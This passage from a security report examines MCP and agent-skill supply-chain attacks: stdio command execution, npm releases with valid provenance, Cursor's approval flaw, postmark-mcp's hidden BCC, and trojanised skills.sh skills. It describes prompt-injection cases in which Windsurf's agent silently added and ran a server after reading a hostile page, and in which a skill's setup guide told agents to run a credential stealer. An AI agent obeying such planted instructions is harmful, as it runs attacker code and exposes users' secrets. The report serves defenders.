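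Anthropic refused to change the design. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic as telling OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". The file is the client's configuration, which stores the commands. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio and to make developers responsible for securing their own code.

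Anthropic's argument works when the user and the owner of the machine are the same person. Someone who adds a server to a desktop client is choosing to run a program, and the client can show them the command first, as the protocol now requires for one-click installation. OX also found weaknesses in Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, but reported that an attack on any of these needed some action by the user.

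The argument does not work for hosted services, where the user giving permission may be an attacker and the machine belongs to someone else. Letta AI, a platform for building agents, listed only remote servers in its menus. OX Security found that Letta's own machines would also accept a stdio command, altered a request to include one, and ran commands on the company's live systems. In LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, an attacker didn't need to log in. OX found more than 915 copies open to the internet.

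It also failed in the code editor Windsurf, where the AI agent could edit the configuration file. In OX's demonstration, a victim copied a prompt from a hostile website. The site then sent hidden instructions to Windsurf, which added a new server to the file without showing the change and immediately ran that server's command. OX calls this a "zero-click" attack, which is an overstatement because the victim had to visit the site and copy the prompt. However, Anthropic's reply refers to a chance to approve or refuse the change, and nobody had that chance here.

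These cases show that real products were unsafe, but not necessarily that the kits were at fault. In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, Hirschberg (2026) points out that many developer tools, including Git, npm, Docker and the notebook program Jupyter, run commands from configuration files. Hirschberg, a co-founder of another security company, accepts OX's findings about individual products but regards the headline as marketing. He argues that running a listed command is what such a file is for, and that the vulnerability arises when an outsider gains control of the file's contents. The security firm Cantina similarly places the vulnerability at the point where a product lets a model or an untrusted user influence the command.

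This seems the better account of where the bugs were. Letta and LangFlow let outsiders choose a command, and Windsurf let its agent choose one after reading a hostile page. Model Context Protocol's project-wide *Security Policy*, which is separate from the policy for the reference servers, states that a malicious server can run any code once the client has started it, and that "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox." A developer who has read this knows to protect the decision about what to start.

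OX replied that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them could not each be expected to discover the danger. Its experience supports this. OX first contacted LangFlow's maintainers on January 11, 2026, and they did not directly acknowledge the problem until March 18. OX listed only three of the ten affected products in its table as patched. A safer default in the kits could have reached many projects at once. The NSA sheet also attributes MCP's security problems to both its design and how people implement and use it.

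OX makes a stronger case for a fix than for the particular fixes it proposes. It suggested that the kits run only commands from an approved list. But one of OX's own targets, the agent-building tool Flowise, already allowed only certain commands and filtered out special characters. OX got past both measures in a single step because Flowise permitted npx, which can run other commands. Many local servers start through npx, so a list that left it out would block a lot of legitimate software.

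OX also suggested a stricter version, in which the developer defines each complete command in advance and users can only choose among them. That would have stopped the attacks on Letta and LangFlow. But it would also prevent users of a desktop client from adding servers that its developer had not foreseen, which is most of what people use such clients for.

OX's most practical idea is a setting, named to make the danger plain, that developers must turn on before the kit will accept arbitrary commands. Many developers of desktop clients would have had to turn it on, and it would then have blocked nothing. But developers of hosted services would have had to consider the danger first, with very little inconvenience to anyone else. Anthropic's point about user permission doesn't address this proposal, because the setting would warn the developer, not the user.

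OX's advice to users includes installing servers only from verified sources, such as GitHub's registry. This guards against impostor servers but not against the weakness OX describes, because the kits already come from the official source.

Hirschberg has a more useful proposal for products like Windsurf. He concedes that AI agents have made the old practice of running commands from files more dangerous. Tools that do this were designed on the assumption that a person would review the file first, and an agent can now rewrite it after reading a hostile web page. He recommends the method of direnv, a program that loads settings for a project folder. Direnv ties the user's approval to a fingerprint of the file's contents and asks again after any edit. This check works only if the agent can't give the approval itself. A hosted service needs a different rule, because an attacker who can submit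 a command could approve it too. The operator has to refuse to run outsiders' stdio commands on the service's machines, since leaving the option out of the menu did not protect Letta.

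## The GHAPPIER attack: a malicious release with valid provenance

The archived reference servers were old programs from the right publisher. On September 9, 2026, npm offered a new, malicious release of another MCP server, `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`, also from the right publisher's account. The release had a valid attestation, so a user who checked its origin would have found nothing wrong. The security company CloudSEK described the attack and its malware, GHAPPIER, in a report on September 20.

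### From commit to public log

Developers have traditionally published to npm with a token, a long-lived secret that they often store in the settings of an automated build service. Anyone who steals the token can publish. Trusted publishing, which npm made generally available in July 2025, replaces the stored token with a new proof of identity for each release:

1. The maintainer tells npm which workflow may publish the package. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists the steps of an automated job. According to GitHub (2025), the maintainer enters the account, the repository and the workflow's filename, among other details.
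2. When the workflow runs, GitHub's build machine takes one commit, which is a saved state of the repository's files, and builds the package from it.
3. GitHub gives the job a signed identity token that states which repository and workflow it belongs to. npm compares this with what the maintainer entered. If they match, npm returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes, as Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains.
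4. The job uses the same identity to sign an attestation through Sigstore, a public signing service, and the attestation goes into a log that anyone can read.
5. npm adds a statement of its own that an authorised user published the package, according to npm's *Generating provenance statements*.

Seth Michael Larson of the Python Software Foundation, whose package registry PyPI also uses trusted publishing, points out that maintainers no longer have to share powerful long-lived tokens with outside systems. This removes a real danger, but npm still accepts ordinary tokens and manual publishing, so an attacker can still use an old token after a maintainer has set up trusted publishing.

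### What a user learns from the record

A green check mark beside a package's version number on npm's website means the package has provenance. npm's *Viewing package provenance* shows how to open the details, which include the source commit, the workflow file, the run that built the package and the log entry. The command `npm audit signatures` checks the signatures of installed packages.

A user who verifies all this learns that GitHub ran a particular workflow on a particular commit, that the job signed for this exact file, and that npm accepted the job as an authorised publisher. This is strong evidence of integrity and good evidence of origin, but no evidence that anyone reviewed the commit or that the code is safe. Build provenance also does not try to connect a package to a verified human, according to OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security.

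Provenance helps only users who read the repository's name and know what it should be. Researchers at Bloom Security found more than 1,500 npm packages whose maintainers had renamed, moved or deleted the repository that npm trusted, or the account that owned it. npm had recorded only the name, so anyone could register the abandoned name and publish a new version of the package. The new version would have had a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository, but because that name had once belonged to the project, a user with an old link would have seen the name they expected. GitHub announced a fix on October 2, and npm now ties a new configuration to the repository's permanent identity at the first successful release. Bloom tested the attack only on its own package, and nobody knows whether criminals used it.

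Even when an attestation names the right repository and commit, the file may contain something that the commit does not. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of libraries for web developers, within about six minutes. According to SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for build systems, the attackers first opened a pull request. TanStack's automation ran the code in it, which planted files in a cache that the release workflow later reused. When the release job started, the planted code took the identity token from the machine's memory and published directly to npm. The attestations named the correct repository, workflow and branch, but a user who read the source there would probably not have found the malware. The attack disproved the claim in npm's documentation that the tokens used in trusted publishing are impossible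 to extract.

SLSA puts npm's provenance at Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* contradicts this by repeating a security company's statement that the packages carried Level 3 attestations. Level 3 also requires the service to stop builds from influencing each other and to keep signing secrets out of the builds' reach. A Level 3 service would have blocked the route the attackers used against TanStack, but not GHAPPIER, because that attacker changed the source code itself.

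### 105 minutes in a maintainer's account

CloudSEK found that someone used the dforge maintainer's account for 105 minutes on September 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The attacker could already push commits to the repository's main branch. They changed three lines of the release workflow so that any push to that branch would start it. Fourteen minutes later, they rewrote the workflow so it could publish unattended.

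The first malicious release, 0.2.20, failed and broke installation of the package. The second, 0.2.21, contained the malware and remained the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds.

The attacker didn't have to forge anything. The release came from the repository that the maintainer had registered with npm, through its own release workflow. GitHub built the package from the attacker's commit, and the attestation in Sigstore's log identifies that commit. Nobody altered the file afterwards, so `npm audit signatures` would have accepted it. CloudSEK wrote that "Every action in this report is an authorised action taken with a stolen key", and found no exploited flaw in GitHub, npm or any package.

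Trusted publishing had removed the need for a stored npm token, but it also meant that anyone who could push to the main branch could publish. If publishing had required a token that only the maintainer held, the attacker would have needed that token as well. But many projects keep their npm token in the repository's settings, where an altered workflow could also use it, so the older method would not necessarily have been safer.

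The malware's first stage was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file. It started a four-stage chain that ended in a remote shell, a program that lets an outsider run commands on the machine, and it deleted itself from disk as it ran. The chain started when the user launched the MCP server, so installing version 0.2.21 alone did not run the malware. A check limited to suspicious activity during installation would therefore have missed it. An approval prompt before each tool call would have come too late, because a client has to start a local server before calling its tools.

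CloudSEK could not establish how the attacker got into the account, but it suspects that a malicious extension or package had infected a developer's machine. It traced GHAPPIER across at least 65 public repositories and 22 accounts. A second piece of malware in one victim's repository exactly matched PolinRider, a campaign known since March 2026 for stealing credentials. CloudSEK considers PolinRider the most likely route into the account, but this is an inference from the matching malware.

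Other researchers attribute PolinRider to North Korea, but CloudSEK's one independent check did not confirm this. CloudSEK also found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organisation. That is somewhat reassuring, although malware that deletes itself leaves less evidence, and individual developers may have run it.

### Red Hat's npm packages

A large vendor with a security team had a similar failure three months earlier. On June 1, an attacker published malicious versions of 32 packages under `@redhat-cloud-services`, which npm reserves for the software company Red Hat, so checking the namespace would not have revealed the attack. The packages contain interface components and other code for Red Hat's Hybrid Cloud Console, a website for its customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* puts the packages' total downloads at roughly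 9.8 million.

Early reports, such as Ars Technica's *Dozens of Red Hat packages backdoored through its official NPM channel* (2026), described compromised npm accounts. Red Hat later found that the attacker had used a GitHub account. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) states that a malicious VS Code extension had compromised the account. On May 29, the attacker used the account to inject malicious code into the packages and changed configuration files to infect other developers' machines when they opened the same folders.

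These releases had valid provenance too. getcommit.dev's *32 Red Hat Packages Had Valid Provenance. All 32 Were Compromised*, which draws on an analysis by the security company Wiz, reports valid attestations on every malicious version. Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) also describes the attestations as valid.

The most detailed description of the method comes from a Reddit post that OffSeq reproduced, so it deserves some caution. According to the post, the attacker pushed a temporary branch containing a workflow called `release.yml`. npm checked the repository and the workflow's filename, and both were correct. The attacker then deleted the branch and never touched the main one. This is consistent with Wiz's finding that the commits were not connected to the projects' normal history.

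Accounts of the timing vary. According to getcommit.dev, someone pushed the hostile commits at 10:53 UTC on June 1, three days after the date Red Hat gives, and had republished all 32 packages by 13:46. The security company ReversingLabs found that the 32 releases took 72 seconds. The Reddit post describes at least four bursts in one afternoon, with new versions appearing as npm removed each batch. ReversingLabs may have timed a single burst, but users were exposed for longer than 72 seconds in either case.

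Researchers at the security companies Aikido and JFrog identified the malicious code, according to Digital Watch's *Supply chain attack compromises Red Hat software packages on npm*. Red Hat disclosed the attack the same day, removed the malicious versions and closed the incident on June 17.

Red Hat found none of its products had been built with the malicious packages. It had released no new version of the Console while they were available, and its process for publishing the website removes installation scripts from packages before deployment. This protects against malware that runs through those scripts, regardless of who published the package, but it would not have stopped GHAPPIER, which ran when the server started. Red Hat's findings cover its own products and services, not every outside developer who might have installed one of the packages.

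### Tracing an attack and stopping one

An attestation makes a bad release easier to investigate. Sigstore's log still contains the entry for version 0.2.21, with the attacker's commit, although the release has been withdrawn from npm's current versions. If a commit disappears, npm displays an error beside the provenance, as GitHub (2023) explains, so a user at least knows the source is no longer available.

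The record also helps investigators work out how the attacker published. For dforge, it pointed to the project's own workflow, so investigators needed to check the history of recent pushes. Missing information was the clue in a September attack on software from MemTensor, which makes a memory system for AI agents. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reports that the malicious npm releases lacked the source commit reference that the project's normal build process would have left. This suggested that someone had taken over a publishing account and bypassed the build.

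Build records don't always show how an attacker first got in. When an attacker compromised packages from the AsyncAPI project in July, Microsoft (2026) could show that a vulnerable workflow had run before the hostile pushes. It could not show how the attacker had obtained the credential. Someone had demonstrated the weakness in April, and a proposed fix was still under review when the attack happened.

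Attestations still protect well against an attacker outside the build. If someone replaced a package on a company's internal mirror, the altered file would no longer match the signed record. An impostor also cannot get an attestation that names a repository they do not control. SLSA was referring to these dangers when it compared provenance to a tamper-evident seal and a factory stamp.

SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* notes that security advice after earlier attacks had converged on scanning packages and demanding attestations. Attackers have since adapted. In August, someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a caching library with about 127 million weekly downloads, and published malicious versions with valid provenance. The same month, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten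 more malicious versions, all with valid provenance. These cases show that an attacker who controls a build gets the attestation without extra work, but they don't show how common such releases are among the many legitimate ones with attestations.

In three of the attacks, there was a warning sign that verifying the attestation would not have revealed.

| Attack | How the attacker reached the build | Warning sign |
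|---|---|---|
| dforge-mcp | Pushed to the main branch | A change to what starts the release workflow |
| Red Hat | Pushed a temporary branch | A release from a commit outside the project's normal history |
| TanStack | Planted files in a shared cache | Releases published during runs that ended in failure |

CloudSEK recommends an alert when someone changes what triggers a release workflow. For dforge, this would have given 14 minutes' warning before the workflow could publish. That might be enough for a company with staff on duty, but a volunteer could be asleep, and an alert sent only to the compromised account might reach nobody else. An alert that covered only the main branch would have missed the Red Hat attack. SLSA also suggests an alert for any package published during a failed run, which it estimates would have detected the TanStack attack within minutes.

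Users can delay installation without the maintainer's cooperation. A client set to install only versions at least a day old would have skipped dforge's 0.2.21, and probably the malicious Red Hat and TanStack releases. Researchers can detect malicious releases quickly. In October, they identified a malicious release of Tensorlake's kit for running AI agents about 11 minutes after it was published, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026).

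The delay works only if somebody else finds the problem in time. It also holds back security fixes, though a company can make exceptions for urgent ones. For most updates, waiting a day does little harm, especially when a fix has already taken months, as it did for Anthropic's Git server. Waiting would also have protected dforge's users better than checking a list of known threats, because neither the maintainer nor the main public vulnerability databases had issued an advisory when CloudSEK published its report 11 days after the attack. Pinning an earlier version would have avoided the release too, but anyone who pinned 0.2.21 during those 35 minutes would have kept the malware.

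Users could also require evidence that someone reviewed the source. SLSA's newer standard for source code records whether a project's review rules applied to a commit, and a client could reject releases without this record. This would make an attack through a single stolen account harder. It would also exclude many honest projects whose only maintainer has nobody to review the changes.

npm now offers a check at the point of release. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), which appeared six days before the dforge attack, recommends that workflows only place a new version in a queue, where a person must approve it before anyone can install it. npm scans the package for malware first, though its scanning presumably let 0.2.21 through. With a queue, the attacker would have needed the right to approve releases as well as the right to push code. The maintainer might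 also have noticed a release that they had not made. The protection is weaker if the same infected computer gives access to both accounts, or if the maintainer approves releases as readily as Claude Code's users approve commands.

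## Cursor, postmark-mcp and skills.sh: tools that changed after they were trusted

The attacker who published the malicious release of dforge's MCP server benefited from the trust that earlier releases had earned. That attack required access to someone else's account, but trusted tools can also become harmful without a hijacked account. In the code editor Cursor, a colleague could change a server's configuration after the user had approved it. The publisher of an email server and the owner of a set of copied skills each offered harmless versions first, then harmful ones under the same names.

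### What Cursor's approval covered

A Cursor project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers, with each server's name, the command that starts it and the command's arguments. Teams often share projects through a Git repository, so one person's edit to this file reaches everyone else when they next synchronise. Cursor reads the file whenever someone opens the project, and it asked users to approve each server the first time that server appeared.

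*CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), a report from the security company Check Point, showed that Cursor tied this approval only to the server's name. If someone kept the name but replaced the command, Cursor ran the new command without asking again. In the demonstration, the victim approved a harmless command, which the researchers then replaced with one that gave them remote control of the machine. The new command ran every time the victim opened the project, giving the attacker lasting access.

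The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), lists Cursor versions up to 1.2.4 as affected. An attacker needed write access either to a branch the victim was using or to files on the victim's machine. Someone who can write any file on a machine can usually run programs there in other ways, so the shared branch is the more worrying route. A colleague with write access could also add harmful code to the project itself, but that code might be reviewed and would do nothing until somebody ran it. The changed configuration took effect as soon as the victim opened the project.

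Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, triggers another approval prompt. The change has no effect until the user accepts it, so the approval now covers the entry's contents as well as its name.

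The entry still only describes how to start a program. In one version of the demonstration, the command ran a script stored in a separate file. If somebody edits such a script after a user approves the command, the configuration stays the same, so checking only the configuration would miss the change. It would also miss a new release of a package if the approved command fetches the latest version from npm. Check Point's report doesn't say whether Cursor 1.3 checks anything beyond the configuration.

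### An email server with a hidden recipient

Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, publishes an MCP server on GitHub that lets AI assistants send mail. In September 2025, a developer copied the code and published it on npm under the same name, `postmark-mcp`. Postmark said it was not involved in the package and had not published its server on npm before. A user who checked Postmark's documentation could therefore have found that the package was unofficial before it contained anything harmful.

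The security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp worked properly for fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16 then added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address linked to the developer. The emails could include password resets, invoices and confidential documents. According to Koi, the developer appeared to use his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects, so looking him up might have reassured a cautious user.

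postmark-mcp turned malicious about two days after its first release, although Koi describes the attack as an example of a tool that can be legitimate for months first. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates version 1.0.0 to September 15 and version 1.0.18 to September 17. The Hacker News (2025) dates the first malicious version to September 17. A long list of releases can make a package look mature even when, as here, the developer has only published often.

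The malicious versions may have been available for as long as eight days, since Snyk found the package gone on September 25. Many users may have received the harmful code the first time they installed the package. Waiting a day before installing a new version would have avoided the malicious dforge release, but it would not have protected these users. A list of known malware that relied on OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) would also have come too late, because OSV published that entry on September 26.

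Estimates of the damage are rough. Koi guesses that the developer received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, counted each of these 300 or so as a separate organisation, and assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads, which would include clean versions. Neither figure measures how many emails the developer actually received.

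An approval prompt would not have revealed the copying. In the code Snyk published, the main email tool takes a recipient, a subject, the text and a few optional inputs, but has no input for blind copies. The server added the hidden recipient after it received the call. A user who read the prompt carefully would have seen the correct recipient and message, and the model would have received an ordinary confirmation that the email was sent.

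Comparing version numbers might not have helped either, because the program in release 1.0.18 still reported its version to clients as 1.0.0. The hidden recipient would have appeared in the mail service's logs, which both Postmark and Koi advised users to check. The developer deleted the package from npm, but this did not affect installed copies, so users had to remove those themselves.

### Copied skills on skills.sh

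The cloud company Vercel runs skills.sh, a registry of skills for AI agents. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign there in July 2026 against users of two AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. The attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name similar to Paperclip's and copied the project's source code, including its skills. The registry first recorded installs of the copied skills on July 5, when their files were still identical to the originals. One skill already showed 2,264 installs.

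On July 11, the attacker added a setup guide to the skills. Agents that followed it would download and run a program that searched the machine for login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. On a Mac or Linux machine, the program looked in 127 places and sent what it found to the attacker. The skills kept their names and install counts, and that day they ranked eighth on the registry's trending list.

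Each skill's main file still described an ordinary task. An agent opened the setup guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Many legitimate skills also use separate files, to keep unnecessary text out of the model's context, but a reviewer who read only the main file would have missed the attack. The guide also described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents against using the genuine package.

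By the time Zenity found the skills on August 1, their combined install counts had passed 1.7 million. Several skills came from one repository, so the same person could be counted several times, and Zenity Labs does not know how many people were affected. Installing a skill did not run the malware. At first, an agent had to follow the setup guide or run other malicious code from the campaign. On July 30, the attacker added code that ran automatically during installation of the fake Paperclip program.

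The clean period probably accounts for only a small part of the total. On July 11, the 24-hour trending list showed 46,600 installs across six skills, and the skills remained available for three more weeks. But those first six days let the attacker get harmless files listed and start building an install count. A user who saw the count later couldn't tell how many people had installed the clean version and how many the harmful one.

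Researchers found one of the same attacker's malicious packages on PyPI within two hours on July 13 and another within an hour on July 20, while the harmful skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days. One likely reason is that the PyPI packages contained the program that stole credentials, whereas the skills contained written instructions for downloading it. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of skills from several marketplaces, warns that conventional malware scanners often cannot detect attacks that rely on prompt injection.

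Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* describes scans by three security companies. If the scans flag a skill as malicious, the registry hides it from its leaderboard and search results. The Paperclip copies kept trending through July, so the scans had presumably not flagged them. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still had to delete installed copies by hand.

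### Complete mediation

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out design principles for protecting information on shared computers. One principle, "complete mediation", requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorised. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also urged scepticism about saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If someone's authority changes, the system has to update the remembered result.

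Cursor broke this principle directly by storing an approval under a name and reusing it after the command behind that name changed. With postmark-mcp and the copied skills, people relied on an old result themselves. Someone who had used a clean version might install the next one without checking it, and someone who saw a high install count might assume that earlier users had tested the same files. In all three cases, the name did not reliably identify what would run.

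Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about checks that a computer makes, which are quick to repeat. A person would take much longer to review a server every time it starts, and would soon approve it out of habit. But a client can automatically check whether a tool has changed since the user approved it, and prompt the user only if it has.

### Binding approval to content

A client can make this check with a hash, a short string that serves as a file's fingerprint. Docker uses hashes to pin code. With a modern hash function, an attacker cannot in practice make a harmful file that has the same hash as an approved one.

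Suppose that on Monday a user approves the stranger's mail server from the earlier example. The client stores three hashes with the approval and recomputes them each time before starting the server. On Thursday, the publisher releases a version that secretly copies emails. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| What the client hashes | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
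| The program's files | 7f3a | c218 |
| The tools' names, descriptions and inputs | 91bd | 91bd |
| The start command or web address | 04ee | 04ee |

The first hash no longer matches, so the client asks for approval before starting the server. Because it stored the three hashes separately, it can show the user that the code has changed but the description has not. Postmark-mcp made this kind of change, which a client that hashed only the description would have missed. In the Cursor demonstration, the hash of the start command would have changed. The attacker's new setup guide on skills.sh would have changed the hash of the skill's files.

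*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, notes that clients have no built-in way to check that a tool has not changed since it was approved. It recommends storing hashes of approved tool definitions and alerting users when the definitions change. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends tying trust in a skill to a hash of its content at installation.

*ETDI* (2025), a proposed extension to the protocol, combines hashes with signatures. The publisher signs each tool definition and must issue a new version for any change. The client verifies the signature and compares the definition's hash with the one it stored. If the hash differs, the client asks for approval again, even if the version number is the same. The signature protects against outsiders who alter a definition, but postmark-mcp's developer could have signed the clean and malicious versions with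 the same key.

The command-line tool for installing skills already records a suitable hash of each skill's folder. According to the tool's documentation, hosted by Mintlify, this hash changes when any file in the folder changes. When a user checks for updates, an online service compares the hash with the latest copy on GitHub, and any difference appears as an available update. Someone who had installed the clean Paperclip skills could therefore have been offered the harmful version as an ordinary update. The tool could use the same comparison to show what had changed and prompt the user to decide whether they still trusted the skill.

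A client should also keep each user's approvals outside the project, where colleagues can't edit them. The skills tool can put its hashes in a file that a team shares as part of the project. This helps colleagues see which version they are meant to have, but an attacker with write access to the project could change a skill and its recorded hash together. The Cursor attack assumed this kind of access.

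### More prompts, and changes a hash cannot detect

The obvious drawback of asking for approval after every change is more prompts. Correcting a spelling mistake changes a file's hash just as a harmful edit does, which is why Cursor now asks again even after an added space. A user with ten servers that each changed every two weeks would see 260 extra prompts a year. These interruptions would be frequent, since even silent changes to what a server advertises are common in the official MCP Registry.

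Frequent updates could also make users less careful just before an attack. Someone who installed every version of postmark-mcp would have approved more than a dozen harmless releases in about two days before reaching the malicious one. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that many people would approve that one too.

A client can make the prompt more useful by showing what changed between versions. In postmark-mcp, the important change was a single line containing an unfamiliar email address, which even a non-programmer might have questioned. Most updates are much longer and harder to judge. A company could have one qualified person review each new version and then distribute the approved hash to everyone else, so that colleagues don't each have to make the same decision.

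Users can avoid the prompts by never updating, but then they keep old flaws. *From Registry to Repository* (2026), a study of how developers adopt and maintain skills, found that 53% of the skills received no updates after adoption. Binding approval to content would cause few extra prompts for such skills.

A hash doesn't help if the first approved version is already harmful. Anyone who first installed postmark-mcp after September 17 would probably have approved the version that copied emails, and every later check would have passed as long as that version stayed the same. The first approval still needs a review of the tool, or evidence that someone competent has reviewed it.

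With a remote server, the client can hash only the web address and the descriptions it receives, because the program stays on the operator's machine. If postmark-mcp had run remotely, its developer could have added the hidden recipient without changing either hash. *ETDI* allows a tool definition to include a hash of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts. That hash wouldn't have exposed the change either, since the server would still have accepted the same requests. To discover the change, the user would have had to find the copied emails in the mail logs or trust the operator to report it.

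Local tools can have the same weakness if they download code while running. The setup guide on skills.sh fetched its program from the attacker's server each time, so the attacker could replace the program without editing the skill. *MCP-38* describes a similar attack on servers that load their main code from another website. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* recommends requiring skills to pin any outside software their scripts use. A client could enforce this by refusing to run a downloaded file unless its hash appears in the files the user approved. This would block some legitimate tools that always fetch the latest version, but without the check, their users would be approving future code they cannot review.

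## Corelight and Asana: what self-hosting and vendor hosting guarantee

People who run a server on their own machine can inspect its files and stop them from changing, which is a good reason to prefer self-hosting. But measurements by the network security company Corelight show that a self-hosted server may change even when its user hasn't updated it. Help Net Security reported the measurements in November 2026 in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*.

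In its own lab, Corelight examined an administrator's workstation on which AI coding assistants used several MCP servers. The configuration named an exact version of each server. James Lagermann, a director at the company, found that one server had run with 15 different sets of packages in five weeks, although nobody had edited its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 had changed version, including the MCP software kit and the packages that handle encryption and login tokens.

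### Why pinning the version was not enough

A server usually relies on packages by other developers, called dependencies, which have dependencies of their own. The assistants started their servers with uvx, a launcher that downloads a Python program and runs it, much as npx does for JavaScript. It works roughly like this:

1. The configuration tells uvx which version of the server to run.
2. Uvx downloads that version and reads the list of packages it needs. The list usually allows a range of versions, such as "3.0 or later".
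3. For each package, uvx normally takes the newest version that fits, and does the same for the packages that those packages need.
4. It stores the result in a cache and reuses it at later starts. When it rebuilds the cached copy, it repeats steps 2 and 3 and may end up with different packages.

Developers can prevent this with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, including the indirect ones. One community server on the workstation came with a lock file, but uvx ignored it and chose versions of the server's roughly 60 dependencies again at each rebuild. The changes were in other people's packages, so a client has to hash everything the launcher installs, not just the server's own files, to detect them.

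The cache gave some protection. The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, but the cache held only 19 builds of it, about one every two days. Suppose a malicious version of one dependency were available for 36 minutes, about as long as the malicious dforge release was the latest on npm. With evenly spaced rebuilds every two days, the chance of picking it up would be about 1%. If uvx had fetched packages at every start, roughly once an hour on average, the chance would have been more than half. Even with the cache, a version that stayed up for a full day would have about a 50% chance of being picked up. An attack of this kind happened in June 2026, when a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm infected MCP-themed packages on PyPI and tried to steal the keys of AI coding assistants.

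Because the servers ran locally, any such package on the administrator's workstation would have given other people's code access to the systems where it could do the most harm. The servers there made more than 1,600 connections in a week to 11 management systems, including the one for the company's firewall.

Changes in dependencies can also alter how a tool responds. *ProbeID* recorded responses from tools on 16 servers with pinned versions and later repeated the calls. In between, four servers had to be reinstalled from npm at the same versions, and three tools then responded differently. Only the wording of error messages had changed, which is harmless, but the change came from an unpinned library, and a more important one could have come the same way.

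The common advice is to pin only the server's own version. Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions*, a software vendor's blog post, recommends adding a version number to the uvx entry and calls this a ten-second fix. This is worth doing because it keeps the server's own code from changing. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) found an unpinned package in 24.5% of the 1,063 agent set-ups it examined that had an MCP configuration. But Corelight's administrator had already pinned the server's version. Archestra's advice to pin container images by hash is better because it also keeps the packages inside the image from changing.

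Corelight's result also complicates Google's rule that users should turn off confirmations only for servers they completely control. The administrator ran the server, chose its version and owned the machine, and would probably have considered this complete control, but the maintainers of dozens of packages could change what ran there.

To find out how common the problem was, Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetches dependencies from a public registry, either at every start or at each installation or image build. The sample was small and not random, and fetching packages once at installation is much less risky than fetching them at every start. Lagermann said that every administrator he had talked to was using at least one affected server, but not how many administrators that was. After he notified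 the people responsible for the 23 servers, one vendor began repackaging its server, and a company that hosts a marketplace for agents added the issue to its security reviews.

### Freezing a server and keeping it current

Corelight then tried to stop the changes on five servers. It pinned each to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, turned off update checks and started the installed copy directly. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started the five servers 457 times, and each server's package list still matched the one from installation day. The trial was short, but the result is unsurprising because a server that downloads nothing when it starts has no obvious way to get new packages.

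The drawback is that frozen code gets no fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have installed that day, and some of them mattered for security. Freezing a server blocks the security fixes in uvx's automatic updates as well as the new risks.

An old copy of a server can lack a safer default introduced later. According to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), if a call to create a repository gives only a name, version 1.3.0 of GitHub's own server makes the repository public and version 1.4.0 makes it private. A user who had frozen their copy at version 1.3.0 would keep the riskier default without having chosen it. An agent could then put confidential code into a repository that anyone can read, even though its call was valid and the server worked as designed.

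*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that no authority can impose secure versions of MCP servers, so attackers can keep using a known flaw until each user updates. Users may not hear of the flaw because, according to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), there is no vulnerability database for MCP servers. For servers started through npx, a lock file at least gives scanners a list of dependencies to check, which they would otherwise lack.

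Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night, updates any affected server the next morning, and records what changed. Few individuals would do this by hand for ten servers. Docker automates much of it for the servers in its catalogue. For everyone else, a sensible compromise is to rebuild the lock file on a schedule, using only package versions at least a day old, with exceptions for urgent security fixes. This keeps most of the benefit of freezing, and the user still decides when the code changes.

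### Asana's shared server

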